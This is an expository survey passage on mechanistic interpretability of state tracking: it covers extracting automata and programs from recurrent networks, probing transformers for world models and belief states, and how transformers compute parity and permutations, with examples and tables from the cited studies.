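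*From Word to World* (2025) tested a related ability by measuring how well language models predict the next state of text-based environments. In an environment for science tasks, three examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 57% to 73%, and open models trained directly on such transitions reached 98%. Language models can therefore learn to predict the effects of actions very well, but these results don't show whether they treat different histories that lead to the same state alike.

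### What a model learns next

A second study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), looks at how a model learns new tasks instead of the answers it already gives. They argue that an ordinary probe can't show which description of the state a model relies on, because many descriptions may be readable from the same activations. Their alternative, the inductive bias probe, trains the model briefly on a small new task and examines how it generalises.

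For Othello, each board position gets a random label, 0 or 1, and the model is trained on a few examples. A model that generalises by board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, even if neither was in the new training data. Across many such tasks, it should also give different labels to different boards reasonably often. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had not made the model more likely to generalise by board.

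The models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues later found a similar grouping in the random-walk model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. That model also has an accurate map, and the grouping helps because the model can still make a legal turn when it confuses two such intersections. A model that groups states by their legal moves can therefore also represent those states in more detail.

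In the best-known result of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The search returned five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. For a model given the true state, the search returned the correct law every time. The strange formulas suggest that the transformer's predictions followed no simple law, since a search of this kind has to return some formula.

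*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how the model receives positions. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn from data which bins are neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which makes it hard to calculate the distance that Newton's law requires. Liu and colleagues instead used coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training to stop small errors from building up.

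The outcome then depended on how much of the past the model could use. Linear probes could recover the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's description of orbits, when the model used 100 positions, and the force almost perfectly when it used only two. This makes sense because two positions give the planet's velocity, and predicting the next one also requires its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The model with the longer history made better long-range predictions, so a model can predict orbits well without representing force as Newton did. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and a simpler set of orbits, so their results show that the force can be read from the two-position model, but not that the model would apply it to a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe measures.

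## State machines and programs read from hidden states

The navigation studies started from a known map and looked for it in a model's activations. Researchers can also build an automaton from the activations, as they were doing with recurrent networks by the early 1990s. These methods separate two prefixes when their hidden states are far enough apart, whereas L* separates them when adding the same ending to both makes the network's outputs differ.

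### Cutting the hidden space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that the hidden states of a trained network tend to form clusters. They supposed that each state of the automaton the network had learned corresponds to one or more of these clusters. In their networks every hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and their method works like this:

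1. Divide the range of each hidden number into q equal intervals. With N hidden numbers, this cuts the space into q^N cells.
2. Start in the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state, feed the network each symbol in turn, and record which cell the new hidden state falls in.
3. Treat every newly reached cell as a state, and continue from the first hidden state that reached it.
4. Stop when no transition leads to a new cell, then minimise the automaton by merging duplicate states.

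The choice of q can change the result completely. Suppose a network computes parity with a single hidden number, which cycles through 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 as the network reads 1s and doesn't change when it reads 0s. The network accepts when the hidden number is 0.1 or 0.7, which means it has read an even number of 1s.

| Intervals | Cells reached | States after minimising | Strings the automaton accepts |
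|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | All |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | All except those with exactly one 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Those with an even number of 1s |

With two intervals, 0.1 and 0.4 share a cell, so the search never leaves that cell. With three, 0.7 and 0.9 share a cell, and the search continues only from 0.7, which it reached first. The resulting automaton is wrong and has one more state than parity needs. Minimising can't remove the extra state, because it never changes an automaton's outputs.

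L* could not have produced that state. The three-state automaton separates the empty string from 11 because it rejects 1 and accepts 111, but the network rejects both 1 and 111. Weiss and colleagues make the general point that a bad partition can add complexity that the network's behaviour doesn't have.

Omlin and Giles knew that different values of q could produce different automata, several of which might fit all the training strings. They aimed for the smallest q whose automaton fits those strings. In the example, this rule gives the wrong automaton if no training string has more than two 1s.

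Hidden states can also drift. Omlin and Giles trained networks with eight hidden units on 1,000 strings from a ten-state language. On average, the networks misclassified 0.84% of strings with up to 15 symbols, but about 4.6% of strings with 100 or 1,000 symbols. The researchers attribute the increase to internal states that become less stable as strings get longer. An automaton doesn't drift, so one extracted from such a network could classify strings more accurately than the network does, while describing the network less faithfully.

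### Clusters and merged states

A later variant derives the boundaries from the data. The researcher runs the network on many strings, collects the hidden states, and sorts them into k groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each group becomes a state of the machine. Hidden states in the same group may differ in where a symbol leads or whether the network accepts, so the researcher uses the majority outcome.

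The user still has to choose k in advance, and the groups may not match the distinctions that matter. Weiss and colleagues tried up to 100 groups on their bracket networks and got automata that only roughly resembled balanced brackets up to depth three. For the email network, k-means gave an automaton that rejected every string.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, first build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix of the strings in a sample, which amounts to memorising the sample. They then merge two states if the network produces the same output for both prefixes and its hidden states for them point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance). Merging a state with a later one on the same path creates a loop, which lets the automaton handle strings longer than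 any in the sample.

Here κ has the same role that q had earlier. For the language made of ab repeated any number of times, setting κ to 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the automaton was correct but had many duplicate states, and minimising it left two.

Merrill and Tsilivis compared state merging with k-means on the seven Tomita grammars, using 300 strings for each. Both methods found the right automaton for six of them. On the seventh, k-means did little better than guessing, while state merging averaged 99.6% accuracy and found the exact automaton in three of five runs. L* had already recovered all seven.

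They also compared versions of a network trained on the sixth grammar after two and twenty passes through its data. Both had perfect accuracy, but state merging needed far fewer strings to extract the right automaton from the later version. For six of the grammars, the number of states before minimising also tended to fall as training continued. Training seems to pull together hidden states that play the same role, which would reduce the kind of duplication that van Rossem and Saxe found in their parity network. A query algorithm can't detect this change if the network's answers stay the same.

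### Fixed cells against queries

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues tried fixed cells on the networks they had used to test their own method. They chose q = 2, the coarsest possible cut. This gives 256 cells for the eight hidden numbers in Omlin and Giles's networks, but 2^50, or about a quadrillion, for the smallest networks in the 2018 study.

The search through cells did not finish within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. They could process almost no strings of 1,000 symbols, because nearly all of these strings eventually led to a transition that the search hadn't explored. On the strings they could process, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that this accuracy means little, because there were so many cells that nearly every hidden state may have fallen in a different one.

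On the same networks, the query-guided method returned small, accurate DFAs within its 30-second limit, although extraction took the full 30 seconds for six of the nine GRUs trained on ten-state languages. The method can stop at any time because L* always has a complete DFA to return, whereas a search through cells has only a partial DFA until it finishes.

The comparison counts against cells fixed in advance, and much less against using hidden states at all, since the query-guided method uses them too.

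### From hidden states to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) also turn the automaton into a program. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest recurrent network that can learn a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the outputs. This works because the rest of the network can be adjusted to offset a linear change to the hidden state.

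Next, MIPS looks for a pattern in the hidden states. If they form clusters and the number of clusters is a power of two, it treats them as combinations of bits. If they lie on a regular grid, it treats them as integers. For example, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5 apart, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5. This turns the network's update rule into a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it.

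One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from the right. The network that learned this has two hidden numbers, and about 10,000 recorded hidden states form four tight clusters. MIPS labels them with two bits, which turn out to be the digit the network has just output and the carry. The next pair of bits depends only on how many 1s there are among the old carry and the two new digits:

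| Number of 1s | Digit to output | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

With clearer variable names, the heart of the Python program is:

```
digit     = carry ^ x ^ y
new_carry = (carry + x + y) > 1
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program first reads 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. It then reads 1 and 0, and again outputs 0 and carries 1. Finally it reads two 0s and outputs 1, which gives 100, or 4.

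Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, to prove that this program works for any two ten-digit binary numbers. The proof extends from the program to the network only if the lookup table holds for every hidden state the network can reach. This isn't guaranteed, because MIPS builds the table from examples.

A query algorithm for Moore machines would find the same four states, because the current digit and the carry determine everything the network outputs from then on. Inspecting the hidden states also shows that the network has exactly one compact cluster for each state.

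The bit labels are less certain. MIPS can assign two-bit labels to four clusters in 24 ways, all of which lead to the same answers, and it keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The variables also depend on the choice of coordinates. MIPS extracted a program from a network that sums the last five numbers, and each of the program's five variables holds one of those numbers. When the researchers skipped simplifying the weights, they got five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and mix at every step. Both programs compute the sum, so neither set of variables is the only way to describe the network's algorithm.

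MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Since the researchers had discarded every task that their networks failed to learn, the other 30 are failures of extraction. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), lists the kind of formula that each task calls for:

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved | An example it solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 | Sum of the last seven numbers |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 | Parity |
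| Other short formulas | 27 | 5 | Running total modulo 3 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 | |

More than half of the successes are therefore linear tasks, many of which only add or repeat recent inputs. MIPS handled a running total modulo 3 but failed on every modulus from 4 to 8. Some tasks failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no short formula fit it. In others, such as finding the most frequent digit so far, the network used continuous quantities that don't fall into clusters.

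### Testing a state by changing it

When a state corresponds to a region of the activations, researchers can test claims about it by changing the activations. In the adding network, they could move the hidden state partway through a sum from a cluster with carry 0 to one with carry 1 and see whether the next digit changes.

Replacing a recurrent network's complete hidden state with one from another string would prove little, because the network must then continue as if it had read that string. The same kind of test can fail in a transformer, so success is stronger evidence, as when edits made the taxi model navigate from a different intersection.

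### Beliefs about a hidden process

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked in transformers for the states that an ideal predictor would need. Their training strings came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One simple example emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is:

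| Read so far | Next is always 0 | Next is always 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three middle columns are the reader's belief state. The belief after reading x is ηT(x), rescaled to add up to 1, where η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) is the matrix of probabilities for emitting x and moving from one hidden state to another. Two prefixes that lead to the same belief have the same probabilities for all continuations, so belief states play the same role as the states of a PDFA, but there can be infinitely many of them. The belief states of Mess3, a process with only three hidden states, form a fractal when plotted in a triangle.

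Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on strings from Mess3 and used linear regression to predict the belief state from the 64 activations at the end of its last layer. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the regression had not forced the data into the expected shape.

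In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities closely follow the belief state, and a good predictor needs those probabilities in its last layer anyway, so a second process is a better test. It emits two random bits and then 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The last layer alone did not represent them all, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between these representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore represented differences between belief states that did not affect its next-symbol prediction.

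This evidence is correlational because the regression is only a probe. The researchers also had to know the process to calculate the beliefs they were looking for.

### When the model writes down its states

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) provide some causal evidence in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. They trained a small GPT-2-style transformer to read a list of permutations of five objects and write the combined result after each one. The 60 possible results are the states of the automaton. At each step the model needs only the state it has just written and the next permutation in the list.

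The researchers used activation patching, replacing one component's activations at a time with those from a prompt that leads to a different state. Patching the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, produced most of the effect, mainly in the first layer at the position of the current permutation and in the last few layers at the end of the text. Patching single attention heads had little effect. Since only attention can carry information about the permutation to the end of the text, several heads presumably do this together.

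They then examined individual neurons. Exactly 60 of the 3,600 combinations of a previous state and a permutation lead to any given new state. For each neuron, they compared the combinations that activated it most strongly with these sets of 60. They could assign 90% of the neurons in the last feedforward layer to a state, and about 15% matched a set perfectly.

The patching results are causal evidence that certain layers matter for the answer, but the match between neurons and states is a correlation. The match is also less surprising than it sounds, because the new state is the token the model is about to write, and any model that writes the right token needs something near its output that favours that token. The researchers conclude that the model contains an implicit automaton, but it may be more accurate to say that the network computes the automaton's transitions while the text stores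 its state.

A test of the model's behaviour supports this reading. The researchers divided the permutations into subsets, trained on lists that each drew from only one subset, and tested on lists that mixed them. The transformer made no errors, but an LSTM that had also learned the training task made some. A shortcut based on the list alone would probably have failed on the mixed lists, although the researchers say other shortcuts are still possible. Transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps can use more shortcuts, including ones that skip the automaton's states.

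## Transformers that track parity and permutations

An automaton takes one step per symbol, so it needs 100 steps for a string of 100 symbols. A transformer reads all the symbols at once and has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than 100. If it gives the same answers as the automaton on long strings, it must find the final state by some other method. Researchers have found several such methods, and some of them affect which errors a network makes.

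### Composing steps in pairs

Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on strings of length T with a number of layers proportional to log T. Their proof treats each symbol as a function that maps every state to the next one. In the earlier example of a walker on three squares, who stays in place when a move would go past the edge, "left" maps squares 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 1 and 2, and "right" maps them to 2, 3 and 3. Left followed by right maps them to 2, 2 and 3. The combined move is also a list of three squares, so it takes no more room to store than a single move.

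Each layer composes neighbouring functions in pairs, and eight symbols therefore take three layers:

| Layer | Stretches of the string that now have a single function |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 |
| 3 | 1–8 |

Applying the last function to the starting state gives the final state. Doubling the length of the string adds only one layer, so 1,024 symbols need ten layers. The network doesn't use the state after five symbols to compute the state after eight. It must be wider, though, because each function needs an entry for every state of the automaton.

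Many automata need even fewer layers. Liu and colleagues used the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a result from algebra, to show that the number of layers doesn't have to grow with T for any automaton that can be assembled from counters and resettable memories. This large class doesn't include the automaton that tracks every rearrangement of five objects. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can't track these rearrangements for sequences of every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that researchers believe to be different, are the same.

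These results are about what weights could do. To see what training does, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. None of these networks had enough layers to use one per symbol. Training was unstable, though, and the researchers don't claim that the networks follow the constructions in the proofs. For the walker, they found attention heads that detect visits to the edges, as one of their constructions does.

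### Parity by counting

A transformer needs only one layer to compute parity. Attention can give every symbol equal weight, which amounts to adding up the 1s, and the feedforward part of the layer then takes the remainder after division by 2. For 1011, the sum is 3 and the remainder is 1. The two-state machine for parity never computes this sum, because it tracks only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

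Relying on the count is also a weakness, because a feedforward layer has no general way to take remainders and has to learn from examples which counts are even. In random strings of 100 bits, the number of 1s lies between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time, and only about one string in 1.8 billion has 80 or more. Liu and colleagues trained on at most a million strings. When they changed the proportion of 1s in the test strings, the transformers became less accurate, making errors on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training. Recurrent networks (LSTMs) stayed exact in this test and on strings longer than any in training, where the transformers' accuracy fell sharply.

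This error pattern is evidence about how the network works internally. The two-state machine would handle 80 ones as easily as 50, whereas a network that counts will struggle with counts it hasn't seen. Someone with only black-box access could run the same test by fixing the string length and varying the number of 1s. Liu and colleagues offer counting as one possible explanation, and that caution seems right because the errors don't show where the network keeps the count or whether it computes anything else.

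The researchers could also push transformers towards the step-by-step method by training them to write out each state before computing the next and to attend mostly to recent text. These transformers stayed exact on unusual counts and on longer strings.

### Two algorithms for permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside transformers that track the order of a set of objects. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers, and fine-tuned it on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to output the current order.

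An example with three objects, starting from ABC, could use these four moves:

1. Swap the first two.
2. Swap the last two.
3. Move the first to the end.
4. Swap the last two.

Going step by step, the order becomes BAC, BCA, CAB and finally CBA. What Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm composes the moves themselves, in the same pairwise way as the proof above:

| Moves composed | Effect on any order xyz | Equivalent single move |
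|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yzx | Move the first to the end |
| 3 and 4 | yxz | Swap the first two |
| 1 to 4 | zyx | Swap the first and last |

Applying the last row to ABC gives CBA after two rounds of composition. The order after three moves, CAB, never enters the calculation.

The parity-associative algorithm first determines whether the overall permutation is even or odd, that is, whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Moving the first object to the end takes two swaps, so move 3 is even. The other three moves are odd, so the full sequence is odd. Of the six possible orders, only BAC, ACB and CBA are an odd number of swaps away from ABC, so counting the odd moves eliminates half of the possibilities. Pairwise composition then determines which of the remaining three is correct. With five objects, parity reduces 120 possible orders to 60.

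Li and colleagues considered two further candidate algorithms. A sequential one would apply one move per layer. A parallel one would finish in a fixed number of layers however many moves there were, which is possible for three objects because tracking parity and a count modulo 3 is enough.

### Separating the candidates by patching and probing

To tell the four apart, the researchers used a form of activation patching. They ran the model on two sequences that differed only in the first move. They then reran the second sequence, but after a chosen layer they replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from the first sequence. If the final answer switched to that of the first sequence, the replaced positions still carried the effect of the first move.

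The candidate algorithms differ in how quickly this effect reaches later positions. For eight moves, the associative algorithm has combined moves 1 and 2 at the second position after one layer, and moves 1 to 4 at the fourth position after two. Replacing the activations at only the first three positions after layer 2 therefore doesn't change the final answer, which depends on the combined result at the fourth. Probes can also distinguish the algorithms, because each makes the final order readable at a different depth.

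| Candidate | Positions to replace after 0, 1, 2 and 3 layers | What a probe should read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Orders for one more move with each layer |
| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Orders for twice as many moves with each layer |
| Parallel | All 8, once the few layers it needs have run | All orders after those layers |
| Parity-associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 for part of the effect, all 8 for the part due to parity | Parity early, orders as in the associative case |

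Some of the trained models matched the associative pattern in both tests, and others matched the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or, even for three objects, of the fully parallel algorithm. The model's answers and number of layers are enough to exclude the simplest sequential algorithm, because 12 layers handling one move each could not produce correct orders for sequences of nearly 100 moves. Ruling out the parallel algorithm for three objects required patching and probes.

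In the parity-associative models, a probe could read the parity from early layers. Around the second layer, a probe for the order of three objects gave the correct order a probability of about a third, as expected if only the parity is available. In the associative models, a linear probe could read the parity only at the last layer, if at all.

Parity-associative and associative models also differed in their attention heads. Counting odd moves requires a head that attends to them. For each head, the researchers measured the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd moves than to even ones. The highest scores were 90% for three objects and 84% for five in parity-associative models, compared with 3% and 6% in associative models.

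Li and colleagues stress that matching a pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the corresponding algorithm. The attention in associative models forms a tree with redundant and crossing branches, so the computation is probably messier than the table of moves above.

Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm if they were not, while GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. The researchers could also steer models towards the parity-associative algorithm by first training them to predict only the parity.

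### When the answers give the algorithm away

Suppose someone ran L* on one model of each type, with three objects. Each model outputs the current order, so L* would need only 36 queries, consisting of the six single moves and 30 sequences of two moves. Both models answer such short sequences correctly, so L* would propose the same machine for both, with six states, one for each order. This is the minimal machine for the task, and it contains no sign of pairs or parities.

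Longer queries might separate the models. An experiment by Li and colleagues gives an idea of the length required. They trained five GPT-2 models on sequences that grew in stages from 10 to 100 moves. After the 25-move stage, all five answered perfectly at that length. At 50 moves, the two models learning the associative algorithm could already handle the longer sequences, but the three learning the parity-associative algorithm could not. All five would have passed an equivalence test that used random sequences of up to 25 moves.

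The kind of errors a model makes reveals more about which algorithm it learned than how often it makes them. As sequences get longer, an associative model's accuracy on the parity and on the full order falls below 98% at the same length. A parity-associative model still gets the parity right after it has begun to get the order wrong. With three objects, two of the five wrong orders have the right parity, so a model that errs at random gets the parity right in 40% of its errors. The chance that ten such errors all have the right parity is about one in 10,000. A modest number of queries could therefore identify a model that still tracks parity reliably, provided they are long enough to cause errors in the order but short enough for the model to get the parity right.

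To study what influences which algorithm a model learns, Li and colleagues sorted models after 10,000 training steps by their answers alone. They could do this because they had already probed and patched other models and seen which errors went with which algorithm. Without that work, an observer could conclude that parity is easier than the full order for some models, but would have little reason to think that the rest of the computation proceeds in pairs.

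L* could also learn the errors if its equivalence test supplied long counterexamples. An exact match would then need a large machine, as with the transformers that failed at parity on long strings. For a model whose first error comes after 100 moves, the machine would need at least 97 states. L* would return different machines for the two models, and neither would be readable as an algorithm.

Queries can't distinguish the two types of network if both always answer correctly, and they can miss smaller differences between networks of the same type. In the parity-associative models for three objects, the final activations grouped the six orders into three pairs, each with one even and one odd order. The pairs differed between training runs, but this difference doesn't have to affect any answer.

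### Which states a network confuses

A more recent study extends this use of errors well beyond parity. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers and recurrent networks on many kinds of rearrangement and examined which states they confused. The transformers gave exact answers only near the start of each sequence. After that, most of them still identified a class of possible states, but their choice within the class was no better than a guess:

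| Permutations in the sequence | States in a class | Expected accuracy from guessing within it | Measured accuracy when the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, three objects | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Even only, four objects | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| All, four objects | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| All, five objects | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

In three of these rows, the class is the parity. Even permutations of four objects all have the same parity, so a network has to track something else. Four objects can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and an even permutation can only rotate these three pairings. One transformer got the total rotation right 99.96% of the time and the exact order of the objects right 24.98% of the time.

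Parity and this rotation both depend on how many times each move occurs, not on the order of the moves. When Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier moves in a sequence, the transformers' predictions hardly changed in 28 runs. They also proved that, on random sequences, the accuracy of the best predictor that ignores order approaches one divided by the size of the class. Long training did not overcome this limit in one transformer. After five million updates on permutations of four objects, it was reliable for only the first nine moves, although later in the sequence it was 99.67% accurate on parity.

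The shuffling test needs only queries. In the ABC example, move 1 followed by move 2 gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. If a network makes the same predictions for both orders, and does so for many other reorderings, it has probably stopped tracking the order and is counting.

Recurrent networks made a different kind of error while learning. Zhang and Li followed six of them, at workable learning rates, as they learned to track even permutations of five objects. All six went through a stage in which their answers were usually right about the positions of two particular objects. Only three even permutations fit any given pair of positions, and about a third of the answers were exact. All six networks later became nearly exact, though one then lost the ability. Zhang and Li found no errors of this type in their survey of standard transformers.

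A network could make these errors by tracking only object A, one move at a time. It can update A's position after every move, because a move determines where the object in each position goes. Now suppose the network splits the sequence into two halves and records, for each half, only where the object in the first position ends up. If the first half takes A from position 1 to position 3, the network needs a record of where the second half takes the object in position 3, which it doesn't have. Parity doesn't have this problem, since adding the parities of the two halves gives the parity of the whole sequence. A network whose answers are right about A and no better than guesses about the rest therefore can't have worked only by combining pairs of such summaries.

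The argument covers exact summaries, and a trained network may use something less exact. Zhang and Li report the difference between the architectures as an observation, and one transformer with added feedback connections did go through such a stage. They also tested the inside of the recurrent networks by copying a small part of the hidden state, with three to seven dimensions, from one run into another. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions followed the two objects' positions in the run the part was copied from.

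The gap between architectures persists when the task looks more like ordinary training data. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote permutation tracking as computer code that occasionally prints a variable's value. Linear recurrent networks capable of tracking state learned the task well, but transformers still failed.

### Reasoning that a model no longer writes out

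A transformer can follow an automaton step by step by writing down each state. Researchers can then train it to give the answer directly by removing the written steps a few at a time, which they call internalising the reasoning. Recent experiments mostly suggest that the resulting model uses a shallower computation instead of carrying out the same steps one after another in its layers.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer transformer that had learned in this way to multiply two four-digit numbers. This model was 100% accurate, while a model of the same size trained only on questions and answers was less than 1% accurate. The written reasoning had gone through the multiplication line by line with a running total. In the finished model, the first layer's attention heads each pick out a pair of digits to multiply and store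 the result at earlier positions in the text. The second layer then collects the products it needs for the next digit of the answer, in a pattern that looks like a shallow tree. The attention maps show where information can flow, and a probe could also read a running sum from the activations with much smaller errors than in the failed model.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on automata, mainly counters that add numbers modulo n over 15 to 25 steps. Four-layer transformers failed to learn these tasks from questions and answers alone, but learned them easily when every state was written out, and often stayed accurate as the researchers removed the written states. Some single-layer transformers also succeeded. For a counter modulo 7 over 25 steps, the researchers compared networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers with about the same number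 of weights. Extra width helped more than extra depth, and the 25-layer networks did badly although they had enough layers to compute one step in each.

The internalised models also had the weakness that counting causes. Many that were accurate on ordinary test sequences failed when the sequences contained more large numbers, and in two runs reported in detail, accuracy on such sequences fell as the models wrote fewer steps. Models that wrote out every state lost almost no accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the feedforward layers have to take the remainder of a sum of many numbers, whereas the written method adds only two at a time.

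Prime values of n were harder to internalise, with transformers failing more often on counters modulo 11 and 13 than on those modulo 14, 15 and 16. The researchers suggest that a network can split some counters into smaller ones. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together determine the remainder after division by 15. They prove that splitting a counter reduces the width a transformer needs. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because 16 is a power of a single prime and can't be split in this way.

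Written reasoning may not always be sequential inside the model. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that language models try to solve a problem directly while also writing out the steps, and that the two computations merge in later layers.

Two groups have proved that internalisation works for finding the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits, and the networks in their proofs use different algorithms. Tsilivis and colleagues analyse a one-layer network that starts with written parities of the first bit, the first two bits and so on. As these are removed, the network learns to give each bit in the hidden subset a weight of −1 and every other bit a weight of 0. The written steps went bit by bit, but the final network adds the hidden bits in a single sum, which a fixed function converts to a parity. The researchers built this function into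 the network, so it stays exact for every count, unlike the trained networks that had to learn remainders from examples.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study a transformer that computes parity by combining values in pairs. Its written steps form a tree, with the parities of pairs of bits at the first level, of groups of four at the next, and so on. Training removes the written steps one level at a time, so that the network learns to do those steps internally. In their experiment with 16 hidden bits, the final network had four layers and 100% accuracy, and each layer's attention fell on exactly the two values it had to combine. The researchers had fixed the network's gates and attention mask in advance to match the levels of the tree. Their result shows that training can fill in a tree whose levels are already set, but not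 whether an ordinary transformer would develop one.

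## Several valid internal explanations of one behaviour

Patching and probing distinguished the two permutation-tracking algorithms, even though models using either one gave correct answers. But the researchers were choosing among four candidates, and a fifth might have passed the same tests. Counting the explanations that can pass requires listing them all, which is feasible only for very small networks.

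Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. On two-bit strings this is parity with the answers reversed. Four queries determine the function completely, so explanations can then disagree only about what happens inside the network.

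### Listing every explanation

The XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested the two usual ways of explaining such a network.

One way to explain the network's behaviour is to start with the circuit. The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. This requires a cut-off that turns the neuron's activation into 0 or 1, and a rule, such as AND or OR, that produces the same value from the neurons feeding into it.

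The other way starts with a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. Researchers test these neurons with a form of activation patching. For example, to test whether a neuron holds the value of "A or B", they run the network on 01, where it normally outputs 1, but replace that neuron's activation with the one from a run on 00, where "A or B" is false. The formula gives 0 when "A or B" is false, so the network should now output 0 too. A match is perfect if the network does what the formula predicts for every intermediate value and all 16 pairs of inputs.

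This one network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, each with about 536 valid interpretations on average. The researchers tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches between a formula and a set of neurons, with matches for both formulas.

### One circuit by hand

Méloux and colleagues list the results for a second XOR network in more detail. One of its circuits has two neurons in each hidden layer and 24 valid interpretations. The activation of the first neuron falls into three ranges:

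| Input | Activation | Value with a cut-off of −0.003 | Value with a cut-off of 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 or 10 | Between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes "not both" with the lower cut-off and "neither" with the higher one. The other neuron in this layer also has three ranges, with different numbers. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the circuit needs one neuron for each, and either neuron can take either role. All 24 interpretations pass, but half assign the roles one way and half the other, so the two halves contradict each other about what each neuron computes.

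This contradiction arises only because we require every neuron to stand for a yes or a no. We could resolve it by allowing three values and saying that both neurons hold the number of 1s. The choice of hypothesis class affects internal explanations of a network as much as it affects descriptions extracted by queries.

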